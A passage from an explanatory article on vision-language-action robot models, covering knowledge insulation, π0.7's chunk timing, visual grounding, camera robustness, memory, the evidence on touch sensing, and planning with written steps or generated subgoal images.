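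These zeros probably exaggerate the loss of knowledge. OpenVLA scored 43.0 on the Chinese version of one test and zero on the English version, so in some cases it may only have lost the ability to answer in the expected form. π0.5, whose training included web data, also scored poorly, with 10.0 on the questions about text in photographs. But Hancock and colleagues did not report scores for the VLM it started from, so it is unclear how far its score had fallen.

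A robot can pick up a carrot without being able to read documents, and OpenVLA had the best success rates on the two familiar tasks in the same paper. The loss matters more when an instruction depends on general knowledge. Hancock and colleagues built a VLA that kept over 85% of its original VLM's performance on the image questions. It did far better than OpenVLA when the instruction to pick up a carrot was in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi. It also succeeded in 60% of attempts to pick up the item above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, while OpenVLA hardly ever succeeded.

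Their method describes movements in ordinary language, such as moving forward by 4.2 centimetres. Because this resembles text the VLM already knows, they could train a small set of added parameters and leave the original ones unchanged. They also trained an otherwise identical model that represented digits with rarely used tokens. It scored similarly on the image questions but succeeded in only 30% of attempts at the Ash Ketchum task. A model therefore has to connect the VLM's knowledge to its movements as well as preserve it.

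The method is too slow for most physical work, as a typical cycle of generating movements took 6.1 seconds. The robot could also move its hand but not rotate it. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) instead restores lost abilities after robot training by merging the VLA's parameters with those of a VLM, without further training.

Forgetting may be less of a problem once a VLA exists. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that VLAs forget little when they learn new things in sequence. The result concerns learning after the conversion from VLM to VLA, so it doesn't conflict with the losses that Hancock and colleagues measured.

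### Knowledge insulation

Adding an action expert also puts the VLM's earlier training at risk. The action expert starts with random parameters, so its early outputs are meaningless. Training sends a signal, called the gradient, back through the network to adjust each parameter to reduce the error. If the gradient from an untrained action expert reaches the VLM, it alters parameters that took a vast amount of web data to set.

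Driess and colleagues tried the obvious solution of freezing the VLM and training only the action expert, but it scored 0% on shirt folding. A VLM trained on web images does not extract enough of the information needed to control a robot hand, so its weights have to change too.

Their solution, knowledge insulation, trains the two networks on separate objectives. The VLM learns to predict the demonstrated movements as FAST tokens and continues training on images and text from the web, while the action expert learns the same movements by flow matching. The action expert can use everything the VLM computes, but the software blocks its gradient from passing back into the VLM. The VLM still adapts to robot work through the FAST tokens, which provide a more stable training signal. When the robot is running, only the action expert produces movements, and the FAST tokens aren't needed.

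In one test, the instruction was to put a spoon in a bin. π0 picked up a piece of rubbish instead, while the insulated model followed the instruction. On table clearing, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level of performance. The extra FAST task adds about 20% to the compute for each training step, but the reduction in steps far outweighs this.

The evidence for blocking the gradient is weaker than for the method as a whole. When the training included enough web data, a model without the block also followed instructions well in several tests. On DROID, a public robot benchmark, the insulated model scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the difference could be due to chance. Driess and colleagues also say that their model still sometimes fails to follow instructions, probably because of patterns in the training data. For example, if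 people in the recordings nearly always cleared a certain kind of table the same way, a model can predict their movements from the image and learn little from the words.

### π0.7: how often the robot thinks again

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, from April 2026, combines all these methods. It has a VLM with 4 billion parameters, including 400 million in its image encoder, and an action expert with 860 million (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*). The VLM learns from FAST tokens and the action expert learns through flow matching, with knowledge insulation between them.

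For each chunk, the model receives:

- images from up to four cameras: one at the front, one on each wrist and sometimes one at the rear;
- up to six frames of recent history from each camera, one second apart, which the image encoder compresses so that they take up no more tokens than a single frame;
- proprioception, including past joint positions;
- text giving the task and usually the next step, along with labels for the desired speed and quality;
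- sometimes, subgoal images showing how the scene should look shortly afterwards.

The action expert turns 50 random movements into a trajectory in five steps, while π0 used ten. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements before switching to a new chunk. Most of the company's robots make 50 movements a second, but its UR5e arms, which are longer and heavier, make 20.

| | 50 movements a second | 20 movements a second |
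|---|---|---|
| Length of a whole chunk | 1 second | 2.5 seconds |
| New chunk after 15 movements | every 0.3 seconds | every 0.75 seconds |
| New chunk after 25 movements | every 0.5 seconds | every 1.25 seconds |

A robot that makes 50 movements a second therefore predicts new movements two or three times a second. Between predictions, a simple controller keeps driving the joints towards the commanded positions without using the cameras.

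The model also takes time to compute each chunk. If the robot waited, it would pause visibly between chunks, as *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports for the earlier π0.6 model. So the robot carries on with the old chunk while the model computes the next one. By the time the new chunk is ready, its opening movements are out of date, because the robot has already used the old chunk for that period. If the two chunks disagree at the changeover, the arm jerks.

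To prevent this, the model receives the movements the robot is already committed to and generates only the rest. During training, the software picks a random delay, gives the model the noise-free movements that cover that delay at the start of a demonstrated chunk, and trains it to complete the chunk. With this method and an average delay of 108 milliseconds, π0.6 built cardboard boxes and made espresso faster than when it paused. *Training-Time Action Conditioning* notes that the method is less flexible than an earlier one, because the new chunk has to agree only with the committed movements, whereas the earlier method also took account of later movements in the old chunk. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) also ties the new chunk, more loosely, to some of those later movements.

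π0.7's training covered delays of up to 12 movements, or 240 milliseconds at 50 movements a second. This sets a limit on how quickly the robot can react. Suppose a cup starts to slip just after the cameras have taken the images for a chunk. The next images come 0.3 or 0.5 seconds later, and with the longest delay, the chunk based on them takes effect 0.24 seconds after that. The robot could therefore take 0.54 or 0.74 seconds to begin to respond. With the 108-millisecond delay measured for π0.6, it would take about 0.4 or 0.6 seconds.

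### What this design makes easy and hard

A person or another model can easily redirect the robot in the middle of a task because each chunk depends on the latest instruction. The robot acts on a new instruction within about a second. In π0.7, other models write the next step and draw the subgoal images in the background, while the policy uses the most recent ones.

It also lets one model control several kinds of robot. π0 learned from seven robot set-ups, from a single arm to a two-armed machine on wheels. The largest robot needed 18 numbers per movement, and for robots that needed fewer, the team filled the unused places with zeros. The VLM can also be replaced. π0 started from PaliGemma, a 3-billion-parameter model, and π0.7 started from the newer Gemma 3.

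Reacting quickly is harder, as the timing of the chunks shows, and so is remembering earlier events. π0.7's visual record consists of six frames one second apart, so it goes back only a few seconds. However, the model that writes π0.7's next step also receives a list of earlier steps.

New motions remain difficult because flow matching, like RT-2's action tokens, is used to imitate recorded movements. π0.7 can combine recorded skills in new ways, but its training objective does not reward movements that work better than the recorded ones.

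The need for speed also limits the size of the VLM. In the RT-2 experiments, the 55-billion-parameter model did better in unfamiliar conditions than the 5-billion one (63% against 44%), but it could make only one to three movements a second. Chunks and a separate action expert help by letting the VLM run less often. π0.7's VLM still has to finish its part within a fraction of a second, so it has no time to write out a long plan before each chunk.

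## How precisely must a robot perceive, and are cameras enough?

A policy that produces new movements several times a second must interpret its sensor readings just as quickly. The information it needs from them depends on the task. Perception covers at least six jobs, and no single sensor is enough for all of them. The figures in this table are rough estimates for household work.

| Job | What a task might demand | Usual source of the information |
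|---|---|---|
| Finding the object meant | Picking the phone charger out of five similar plugs | Cameras and a VLM |
| Locating it in space | About 1 cm to grasp a mug, about 1 mm to push a plug into a socket | Cameras at several angles, or a depth camera |
| Judging its pose and material | Which way round the plug is, or whether a cup is china or paper | Cameras, with touch for hardness |
| Sensing contact and force | Holding an egg without dropping or cracking it | Pressure pads on the fingers, or force sensors in the wrist or arm |
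| Knowing the robot's own posture | Joint angles to within about 0.1 degrees | Sensors in the joints |
| Remembering what is out of view | Which of four drawers holds the keys | Stored images or notes |

How precisely a robot must measure its joint angles depends on the length of its arm. If the hand is 70 cm from the shoulder, an error of 0.1 degrees at the shoulder shifts the hand by 1.2 mm, which can be enough to miss a socket.

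An egg needs less accuracy of position than a plug, but more control of force. Suppose two fingertips hold an egg of weight W, each pressing with force F. Friction can support at most 2μF, where μ measures how well the fingertips grip the shell, so the robot needs

F ≥ W / 2μ

A 60-gram egg weighs about 0.6 newtons. If two fingers hold it and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 0.6 newtons. If the shell is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, each must press with at least 1.5 newtons. A camera gives only indirect evidence of how slippery the shell is, and a robot that grips much harder to be safe may crack it.

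A robot can succeed at a task while using more force than it needs, and its success rate may not show this. *GIFT* (2026) compares policies for a robot hand that picks up a cup. One policy succeeded in all 25 attempts both with and without fingertip force data, but it typically gripped with 1.20 newtons of force with the data and 2.55 without it. Another policy received only camera images, with no data on how far its own fingers had bent. In a representative run, its thumb landed on the cup and the hand lifted without picking it up.

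Zipping a jacket combines most of these jobs. The robot has to fit a narrow pin into a slot that its own fingers partly hide, keep it there while the other hand pulls the slider, and stop if the slider gets harder to pull because cloth has caught.

### Finding the object: visual grounding

In visual grounding, a model turns a description such as "the mug behind the kettle" into coordinates in an image. It outputs two numbers for a point, or four for a box around the object. GroundingPI, a 4-billion-parameter model from the Chinese carmaker XPeng and several universities, outputs these numbers as tokens, much as RT-2 outputs movements. Its vocabulary has 1,000 coordinate tokens, so in an image 1,280 pixels wide, neighbouring tokens are 1.28 pixels apart. If the object is absent, the model outputs "None".

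*GroundingPI* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained its model on captioned images, then on labelled points and boxes, and finally by reinforcement learning. In the last stage, the model gives eight answers to each question, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score depends largely on overlap, which is the area the model's box shares with the correct one, divided by the total area the two cover. A box of the right size that lies 2 cm to one side of a 10 cm wide mug has an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67. The scoring also penalises oversized and duplicate boxes, so the model cannot do well by boxing everything.

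The team compared GroundingPI with 44 other models on 34 benchmarks. GroundingPI had the highest average score, slightly ahead of the much larger GPT-6 Astra, but the two models have different strengths.

| Test | GroundingPI | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 34 benchmarks | 73.7 | 71.5 |
| Boxes around objects in crowded scenes | 74.5 | 65.0 |
| Points on objects in crowded scenes | 81.3 | 86.6 |
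| Places described by their position relative to other things | 75.5 | 85.9 |
| Small targets on computer screens | 65.8 | 93.2 |
| Text on scanned receipts | 72.5 | 53.6 |

The average includes receipts and computer screens, so a two-point lead is weak evidence of better perception in a kitchen. GroundingPI's size matters more, because a policy needs a model small enough to run several times a second. Qwen3-VL-4B, a general VLM of similar size, scored only 14.0 on predicting bounding boxes in crowded scenes. A VLA built on such a model starts out poor at locating objects in clutter and has to learn this from scarce robot data.

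Yu and colleagues tested whether better grounding leads to better movement by building policies for simulated robots on GroundingPI and eight other pretrained models. Each policy had the same kind of action expert, the same demonstrations and the same training budget. GroundingPI came first in five of six tests. In the sixth, a humanoid doing familiar tasks succeeded in 37.75% of attempts with GroundingPI and 39% with RynnBrain, a model designed for robots. GroundingPI's humanoid policy reached 28.75% with half of the demonstrations, a percentage point more than the best rival reached with three-quarters of them.

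Its relative lead was largest when two-armed robots trained in tidy scenes had to work among clutter, under different lighting and at different table heights. It succeeded in 17.6% of these attempts, compared with 14.1% for the runner-up. Better grounding therefore helps, but the best policy still failed more than 80% of the time, so finding the object cannot be the only difficulty.

### From a point in a picture to a place in the room

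A point in an image gives an object's direction but not its distance, which is one reason GPT-6 Astra needed depth images in Larchenko and colleagues' tests.

Image resolution also limits how precisely a robot can perceive. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) uses images of 448 by 448 pixels. If a fixed camera's image spans a metre of table, each pixel covers about 2.2 mm. A network can locate an edge more finely than that by combining neighbouring pixels, but this leaves little margin for error when inserting a plug. If a wrist camera's image spans 10 cm, each pixel covers about 0.2 mm, which helps explain why so many robots have one.

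Most VLAs learn which movements go with which images, and never calculate a position in space. The link they learn depends on where the cameras were during training. If somebody knocks a camera and turns it by two degrees, an object a metre away appears to shift by about 3.5 cm. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) confirms that moving the camera can change a VLA's predicted movements even when the scene stays the same. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites a simulated benchmark on which altered camera positions cut the success rate from over 90% to below 30%.

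In *VersaCamVLA*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how moving the cameras affected π0.5 on a real two-armed robot that picked up cubes, stacked them and put a test tube in a rack. The model succeeded in 41.7% of attempts with four cameras in their usual places, and in 13.3% after the team moved them.

Their remedy is an extra encoder that takes images from any number of cameras, along with each camera's position, and produces a fixed-size description of the scene. The encoder is trained so that a second network can use this description to predict how the scene looks from other cameras. The wrist cameras already supply many viewpoints for this training, since they move with the arms. With the encoder, π0.5 succeeded in 53.3% of attempts with the usual camera positions and 58.3% with new ones. The small rise may be due to chance, but the large drop seen without the encoder disappeared.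 Adding a fifth camera, which the policy had not had in training, raised success to 65%.

The method requires the exact position of each camera. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes a VLA that estimates this from the image, but it struggles with extreme viewpoints and high-precision tasks. A manufacturer can avoid much of the problem by bolting every camera to the robot, but that doesn't help a model that has to work on many robots with cameras in different places.

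### Remembering what is out of view

A robot that has shut a drawer can no longer see what is inside. It has to keep very little information (two bits can identify one of four drawers), but a policy that receives only the current images keeps none. In one of Torne and colleagues' tests, a person put an object in one of four drawers and the robot had to fetch it. Without memory, π0.6 opened the right drawer 25% of the time, the same as guessing. When it had to decide whether to add another scoop of coffee to a grinder, it was right half the time.

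Storing every image from a long task would make the policy far too slow, so MEM, the team's memory system, keeps two kinds of record. The first is a short run of recent camera frames, like the one π0.7 receives. The team extended this run to as many as 18 frames covering 54 seconds. The encoder compares patches within each frame, and separately compares each patch with the patch in the same position in earlier frames. For K frames of n patches each, this takes Kn² + nK² comparisons, whereas comparing every patch with every other across all frames would take n²K². With six frames of 1,000 patches, that is about 6 million comparisons instead of 36 million. The encoder then passes on only the result for the current frame.

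The second record is a short written summary of what has happened so far. The part of the model that writes each subtask instruction also rewrites this summary, for example by adding that the robot has picked up a bowl. To create training examples, the team had a language model summarise the steps of recorded tasks and leave out details that no longer mattered. For example, once three bowls of different colours are in the cupboard, the summary lists them only as "three bowls".

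With both records, π0.6 could do tasks that required up to fifteen minutes of memory, such as cleaning a kitchen or fetching the ingredients for a recipe in an unfamiliar kitchen. Without the frames, the robot sometimes kept wiping the same surface indefinitely. It needed the text to keep track of finished steps and to close doors it had opened. A plain list of all past instructions worked much worse than the summary. People seldom repeat a step in demonstrations, so a list that contained "pick up bowl" three times after two failures was unlike anything in the training data. The team tested each policy only ten times per task, so small differences are unreliable, but the drawer task clearly requires memory.

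Memory also makes retries more useful. Torne and colleagues tested robots on a fridge with no sign of which side it opened on. They fine-tuned one policy with memory and one without, using the same human corrections. The policy with memory learned to try the other side after a failed pull, while the one without memory often repeated its mistake.

### The argument that dexterity needs touch

Better cameras and longer memory do not give a robot a sense of touch. Brooks (2025), in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that without one, robots cannot learn to use their hands as people do, however much video their makers collect. He criticises companies such as Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoids on video of people working.

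His argument begins with machine learning's successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language modelling. In each case engineers first put the data into a suitable form, even though the systems seem to have learned from raw data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, image networks look for the same pattern in every part of a picture, and language models divide text into tokens. Much of this work built on older technology for recording and transmitting sound, pictures and writing. People have never had a comparable way to record touch and play it back, so nobody knows what form touch data should take.

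Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden to show that touch matters. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long. He adds that a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors in its hairless skin, about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip.

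The videos are good evidence about how people use their hands, but weaker evidence about what a robot needs. They show one person, and she did light the match. She still had some sense of contact, because she could feel forces through her muscles. She had also relied on her fingertips all her life and had no time to learn another method, whereas a robot trained only with cameras learns to work without touch from the start.

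### Dexterity with cameras and joint sensors

Brooks's view was tested within months. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, had listed the weaknesses of robots that learn from teleoperation, including a lack of touch and a precision that he guessed at 1–3 cm, which is good enough for folding towels. He then proposed 15 household challenges, such as turning a key in a lock, that he thought would require something better.

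Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company fine-tuned π0.6 on less than nine hours of data for most tasks. Its robots used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. They succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and averaged 72% task progress. A vision-language model fine-tuned in the same way, but without π0.6's earlier robot training, never succeeded and averaged 9% progress.

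The robots had no force sensors. Holson had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to need them, and told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras could do. His explanation is that a wrist camera lets a policy infer force from how things bend. The rubber on the fingers deforms, and bread squashes when a knife presses into it. Joint sensors can add a little more information, since a gripper that stops before fully closing is probably holding something.

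Teleoperation gives another reason to expect such results. Operators usually feel little of what the robot touches, so they do the task largely by sight. Each successful demonstration is therefore evidence that the task is possible with little or no touch. But the demonstration data leaves out any task that nobody can do this way.

These results show that a robot can use a key or spread peanut butter without touch sensors. Much of Brooks's argument could still be right, because he was writing about human-like hands that learn from video, while Physical Intelligence used simple grippers and trained its robots by teleoperation. Almost half of the attempts also failed, and Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. Researchers would have to run the same policy with and without touch sensing to find out how many failures it would prevent.

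### What touch adds to the same policy

Yang, Tangri and colleagues (2026), in *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, did this in 1,000 attempts on a real robot arm at the Toyota Research Institute. They fitted each of the arm's two fingers with a pressure pad that has a grid of 32 by 16 points. The policy receives the readings as a small greyscale image, through the same image network that processes the camera images. They trained the policies with ACT, a small single-task method from 2023, on about 200 successful demonstrations per task. Every policy also had two cameras away from the wrist.

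| Task | Wrist camera | Cameras only | Cameras and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a rigid block in a box | Yes | 15/25 (60%) | 15/25 (60%) |
| Put a sponge in a box without squashing it | Yes | 19/25 (76%) | 22/25 (88%) |
| Put a straw through a cup lid | Yes | 26/60 (43%) | 39/60 (65%) |
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | No | 13/60 (22%) | 49/60 (82%) |
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | Yes | 30/60 (50%) | 43/60 (72%) |
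| Push a plug into a socket | No | 9/60 (15%) | 28/60 (47%) |
| Push a plug into a socket | Yes | 20/60 (33%) | 30/60 (50%) |
| Wipe a whiteboard | No | 13/60 (22%) | 43/60 (72%) |
| Wipe a whiteboard | Yes | 28/60 (47%) | 39/60 (65%) |

Touch made no difference on the rigid block, and the gain on the sponge could be chance. It helped most with the opaque bag, where the outside cameras could not show the marker. A wrist camera also raised success on the bag, plug and whiteboard tasks. With the camera, touch added 17 to 22 points, compared with 32 to 60 without it. This fits Holson's view that a close camera can reveal some of what touch would. On the same three tasks, policies with only touch did better than those with only a wrist camera, although the difference on the plug was too small to be sure of.

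Yang and colleagues used one robot, one type of sensor and one training run for each policy, so the exact figures may differ with other robots, sensors or training runs. Even with all its sensors, the robot inserted the plug in only half of its attempts. Better sensing of contact doesn't by itself produce the small corrections that insertion requires.

A general AI model can also use touch to make such corrections. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) reports that when GPT-6 Astra directed a robot to insert a tube in a hole, it succeeded in 99% of attempts with touch and 31% without. When the tube met an obstruction, touch helped the model adjust the tube's angle and position and try another direction.

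### Why touch can make a policy worse

Adding touch to a VLA takes more than connecting a sensor. *ForceVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five real tasks, including inserting plugs and peeling cucumbers, with about 50 demonstrations and 10 to 20 trials for each. The touch input was the arm's own estimate of the forces and twisting on its hand, given as six numbers. Simply adding these numbers to π0's inputs hardly changed the success rate, and in the version of π0 that predicts FAST tokens, the rate fell by more than half. *Visuo-tactile Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation with Auxiliary Tactile Dynamics Prediction* (2026) and *TacInno* (2026), which tests a VLA on four real tasks, also report lower success when touch was added without further changes to training.

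| Policy | No touch or force | Added directly | Added with a special design or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, five tasks | 37.3% | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| π0 with FAST tokens, five tasks | 31.0% | 14.2% | Not tested |
| Visuo-tactile diffusion policy | 42.7% | 33.7% | 59.0% |
| TacInno's VLA, four tasks | 51.5% | 47.5% | 70.5% |

One cause is that the VLM's earlier training included no force readings. In a separate comparison, Yu, Liu and colleagues fed force readings into π0 at different points. Success rose from 45% to 60% when they joined the readings to the VLM's output, and to 80% when they combined the two with their own method. Success fell to 0% when they used a similar method before the VLM, presumably because it disrupted the inputs that the VLM had learned to interpret.

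Another cause is that imitation does little to teach a policy what touch means if images already predict most of the demonstrated movements. Several teams therefore also train the policy to predict its next touch readings, which it can do only by learning how movement and contact are related. This extra training accounts for the gains in the diffusion policy, and *TacInno* uses a related training target. *SimpleTouch* (2026) also trains its policy to predict touch, using a ready-made touch encoder and 50 demonstrations per task. It averaged 77.5% on six benchmark tasks, compared with 66.7% for a rival method that pretrained its policy on touch data. That result weakens Brooks's claim that engineers lack a usable form for touch data, at least for simple pads and short tasks.

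Still, Yang and colleagues added touch directly and saw large gains, so adding it directly does not always fail. Teams that propose a special method also have some incentive to make the plain version look weak. Even with a special method, most attempts in *TacInno*'s plug test failed, although touch raised the success rate from 14% to 38%.

A robot must also respond quickly to what it senses. A pressure pad may give a hundred readings a second, but they are of little use for catching a slipping cup if the policy can't change its movements for a third of a second or more. *FAVLA* (2026) describes a VLA in which the large VLM runs slowly while a small action expert uses fast force readings and updates more often when it predicts a change in contact. On five real tasks, the system succeeded in 88.8% of attempts, 19.2 percentage points more than the best alternative, and its peak force was lower.

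Touch data may help robots that have no touch sensors. *FELT* (2026) describes a model that learns from paired camera and touch recordings to generate touch signals from camera images. On four tasks, policies that used these generated signals did better than policies that used cameras alone, even when they were both trained and run on generated signals. The generated signals add no new measurement of the scene, so the gain probably comes from learning which visual details indicate contact. A company could then put touch sensors on the robots that collect its data and leave them off the ones it sells. This would not help a robot find a marker in an opaque bag, because its cameras can't see inside.

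## Does it help a robot to work out the next steps before it moves?

Most VLAs predict the robot's next movements directly from what it senses. Some first produce a few lines of text, a picture of the goal or a short video of what should happen next. The idea comes from language models, which do much better on mathematics when they write a chain of thought before answering.

If z is the intermediate step, the model's output splits into two parts:

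p(z, a | o, ℓ) = p(z | o, ℓ) × p(a | z, o, ℓ)

The model first produces a plan z from the sensor readings o and the instruction ℓ, then produces the movements a from o, ℓ and z. This can help if both steps are easier to learn than mapping images directly to movements. But producing z takes time, and if the plan puts a cup in the wrong place, the arm may go there too.

### Writing the steps in words

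*Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a VLA to write a short passage before each movement, starting with the whole task and ending with coordinates. The table sketches such a passage for the instruction "put the corn in the bowl", loosely following an example in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025).

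| Part of the text | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Plan | Move to the corn, grasp it, lift it, carry it to the bowl, let go |
| Subtask | The corn is not grasped yet, so move to the corn |
| Movement | The corn is below the gripper, so move down |
| Positions | Coordinates of the gripper, and of boxes around the corn and the bowl |

Each line narrows the options for the next. Before the model outputs the movement, it has already written which object matters, where that object is and roughly which way to go.

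A user can often get a language model to reason step by step just by asking. Chen and colleagues point out that this seldom works with a VLA, so developers have to train it on examples of written reasoning. Robot recordings don't include any, and writing it by hand for thousands of hours of movement would be very expensive. Zawalski and colleagues therefore built software that generates it automatically for large sets of existing recordings.

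*MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, describes a version of this labelling. GPT-5.5, a general AI model, first divides a recording into steps, using the images and sudden changes in the robot's movement. It then adjusts each boundary after a closer look at the frames around it. In a recording of somebody putting bread in a toaster, this moved the start of the step "place first slice in toaster" from frame 160 to frame 158, and the end from frame 343 to frame 346. A final check tests whether the steps are in the right order and make sense together. If a recording fails, the software revises the labels once, and a person deals with whatever is still wrong.

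Writing out the next steps before moving raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points on difficult generalisation tasks, according to Zawalski and colleagues. This required no additional robot data, which can take months to collect by teleoperation. After training on written steps for one type of robot, the model could also write sensible steps for others, including the position of a gripper for which it had no labelled examples.

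### Is it the writing or the training?

The 28-point gain has at least two possible explanations. The robot may move better because it uses the text when it chooses a movement. Or training the network to write the text may have taught it to pick out the right objects, in which case the robot could skip the writing after training. The difference matters in practice because writing the text is slow.

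Chen and colleagues separated these possibilities by training several versions of the same policy on the same recordings and text, with the same amount of computing. They tested three explanations:

- learning to write the text improves what the network extracts from images;
- the text makes the early stages of learning easier, much as worked examples do for a pupil;
- the additional tokens simply give the network more computation before it has to act.

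They ran 121,500 attempts in simulation, on a set of tasks called LIBERO-90, and 444 on a real robot arm.

| How the policy was trained | Text written while the robot works | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| On text followed by movements | Yes | About 90% | Best |
| The same, but with the text missing from some examples | No | About 90% | Better than a standard VLA |
| On text first, and afterwards on movements alone | No | 5.4 points above a standard VLA | Better than a standard VLA, and than the row above |
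| On text and movements as two separate exercises | No | Smaller gain | Not tested |
| With the text supplied as a hint, which the model never learns to write | No | Smaller gain | Not tested |
| With empty tokens in place of text | Empty tokens only | No gain | Not tested |

Empty tokens gave these policies more computation but didn't improve them, which counts against the third explanation. The hint-only version learned from the same text but never had to produce it, and it gained less than the best two versions that did. So the first explanation has the most support. In simulation, the robot performed almost as well when it didn't produce the text at run time.

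Writing the steps out was still best on the real robot, where the tests included unfamiliar objects, new positions and instructions about spatial relations. The difference may arise because LIBERO-90 was nearly solved (the best earlier result was 88.6%), which leaves little room for one good method to beat another. It is also possible that a robot in a messier scene does need to write down where the corn is. Because the 444 real attempts were spread over several policies and kinds of task, the ranking of the two silent versions could easily change if the tests were repeated.

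The policies that wrote out their steps made 1 to 1.2 predictions a second, compared with more than 3.5 for those that did not. The faster policies still beat standard VLAs by 10–19% on the real robot, so a developer can get a good part of the benefit without the delay of writing out steps.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) presents a vision-language-action model with a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes steps in ordinary language between movements. One advantage is that an operator can read what the robot is about to do, whether or not the mode improves the success rate.

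### Do the movements follow the words?

A readable plan is useful to an operator only if the robot acts on it, and the robot may not always do so. Larchenko and colleagues' policy sometimes performed a step too early even when it had correctly predicted the stage of the task.

The most direct test is to change the robot's written steps and see whether its movements change. Zawalski and colleagues had people correct the steps when the robot went wrong, and the policy then completed tasks it had previously failed. With these corrections it also did better on difficult tasks than OpenVLA and a variant of RT-2, even when those models received reworded instructions. The written steps must therefore have had some influence on the movements. The experiment also suggests that the robot already had the skill to do the failed tasks and that its weakness was in planning, because correcting the plan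 was enough for it to succeed.

The kind of written steps also matters. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) tested written steps on the largest collection so far, with 978,743 recordings and about 2,590 hours of robot data. It concludes that the steps must turn an understanding of the task into concrete guidance, such as a description of how the gripper should move or the path it should follow across the camera image.

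This finding is plausible given how VLAs learn. If the text is only "put the corn in the bowl safely", it adds nothing to the instruction, so the second part of the formula, p(a | z, o, ℓ), is as hard to learn as it was without z. If the text includes the direction of the corn, choosing a movement becomes much easier. The finding gives less reason to hope that a robot could use a language model's general reasoning unchanged, since text of that kind is mostly about goals and rarely about where to move a gripper.

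### Drawing the next step

Some guidance is hard to put into words. "Open the fridge door" leaves out where on the handle the gripper should close and at what angle, while a picture of the gripper on the handle shows both.

CoT-VLA, a model from 2025, makes such a picture part of its chain of thought, so the same model generates an image of the goal and then the movements. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 leaves the drawing to a separate world model, a model that predicts how the scene will change. This world model is based on BAGEL, a freely available image generator with 14 billion parameters, which makes it almost three times the size of the policy it serves. It works as follows:

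1. The world model receives the current camera images and a subtask instruction, such as "open the fridge door". The instruction comes from a person or from another model.
2. It draws the scene as it should look at the end of that step, from up to three cameras. The front view mostly shows where the objects should end up, and the wrist views show how the grippers should hold them.
3. The policy receives these subgoal images along with the live camera images, and produces movements that lead from one to the other.
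4. The world model draws new pictures when the subtask instruction changes, or once four seconds have passed.

Ai and colleagues trained the world model on robot recordings and on first-person video of people, using the last frame of each labelled step as the correct answer. They mixed in general image-editing and video data to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned from the web. The timing of the labels greatly affected the quality of the pictures. If a label ends a second too early, for example, the model learns to draw a door that is still half shut.

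The policy also needed training to use the pictures. A picture of the near future makes choosing a movement much easier, since the network only has to find what would turn the present image into the next one. The team included subgoal images in just 25% of the training examples. Most of these were real frames from later in the recording, up to four seconds ahead. The world model generated the others, to get the policy used to the flaws in generated pictures.

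### Where pictures helped, and where they didn't

The clearest benefit came in a test that Ai and colleagues designed to go against the robot's training data. Their recordings contained many examples of moving food from a fridge to a microwave and none of the reverse. When they asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, earlier models did badly. π0.7 succeeded, and the pictures were critical to its success.

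A policy trained on a task in only one direction can learn to ignore the instruction, as can happen with table clearing. The world model was trained on a great many images from outside robotics, so it is less prone to this. If the instruction mentions food in a fridge, it can generate an image of that, which gives the policy a target that differs from the result of its usual routine.

Pictures also helped with instructions that identified an object indirectly, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", and with folding laundry on a type of robot for which there were no laundry recordings. For the laundry, the pictures could show a grasp suited to that robot's arms.

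On several short tasks that were new to the robot, π0.7 did about as well with words alone as with the pictures. These tasks included pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker, wiping headphones and spinning a desk fan. The instructions were simple, and there was probably no strong habit to overcome.

So the pictures seem to work largely as a better form of instruction. This is useful because policies often fail to follow words, but it isn't planning. The world model generates a picture of how the current step should end, and something else has to choose the step. If the robot receives the instruction "put the dish in the fridge" before it has been told to open the door, a picture of the dish on the shelf will not get the dish inside.

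### Predicting video and movement together

World-action models make prediction part of the policy. Most start from a video generator instead of a VLM and learn to predict both what the cameras will see and how the robot should move.

They differ in how much of the video they actually produce when the robot is working. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Without Seeing*, distinguish several designs:

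| Design | What the model does at run time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Video first | Generates a video of the task, then works out the movements that would produce it | UniPi |
| Joint | Generates the video and the movements in one process | DreamZero |
| Movements only | Generates only movements, having learned to predict video in training | Fast-WAM |
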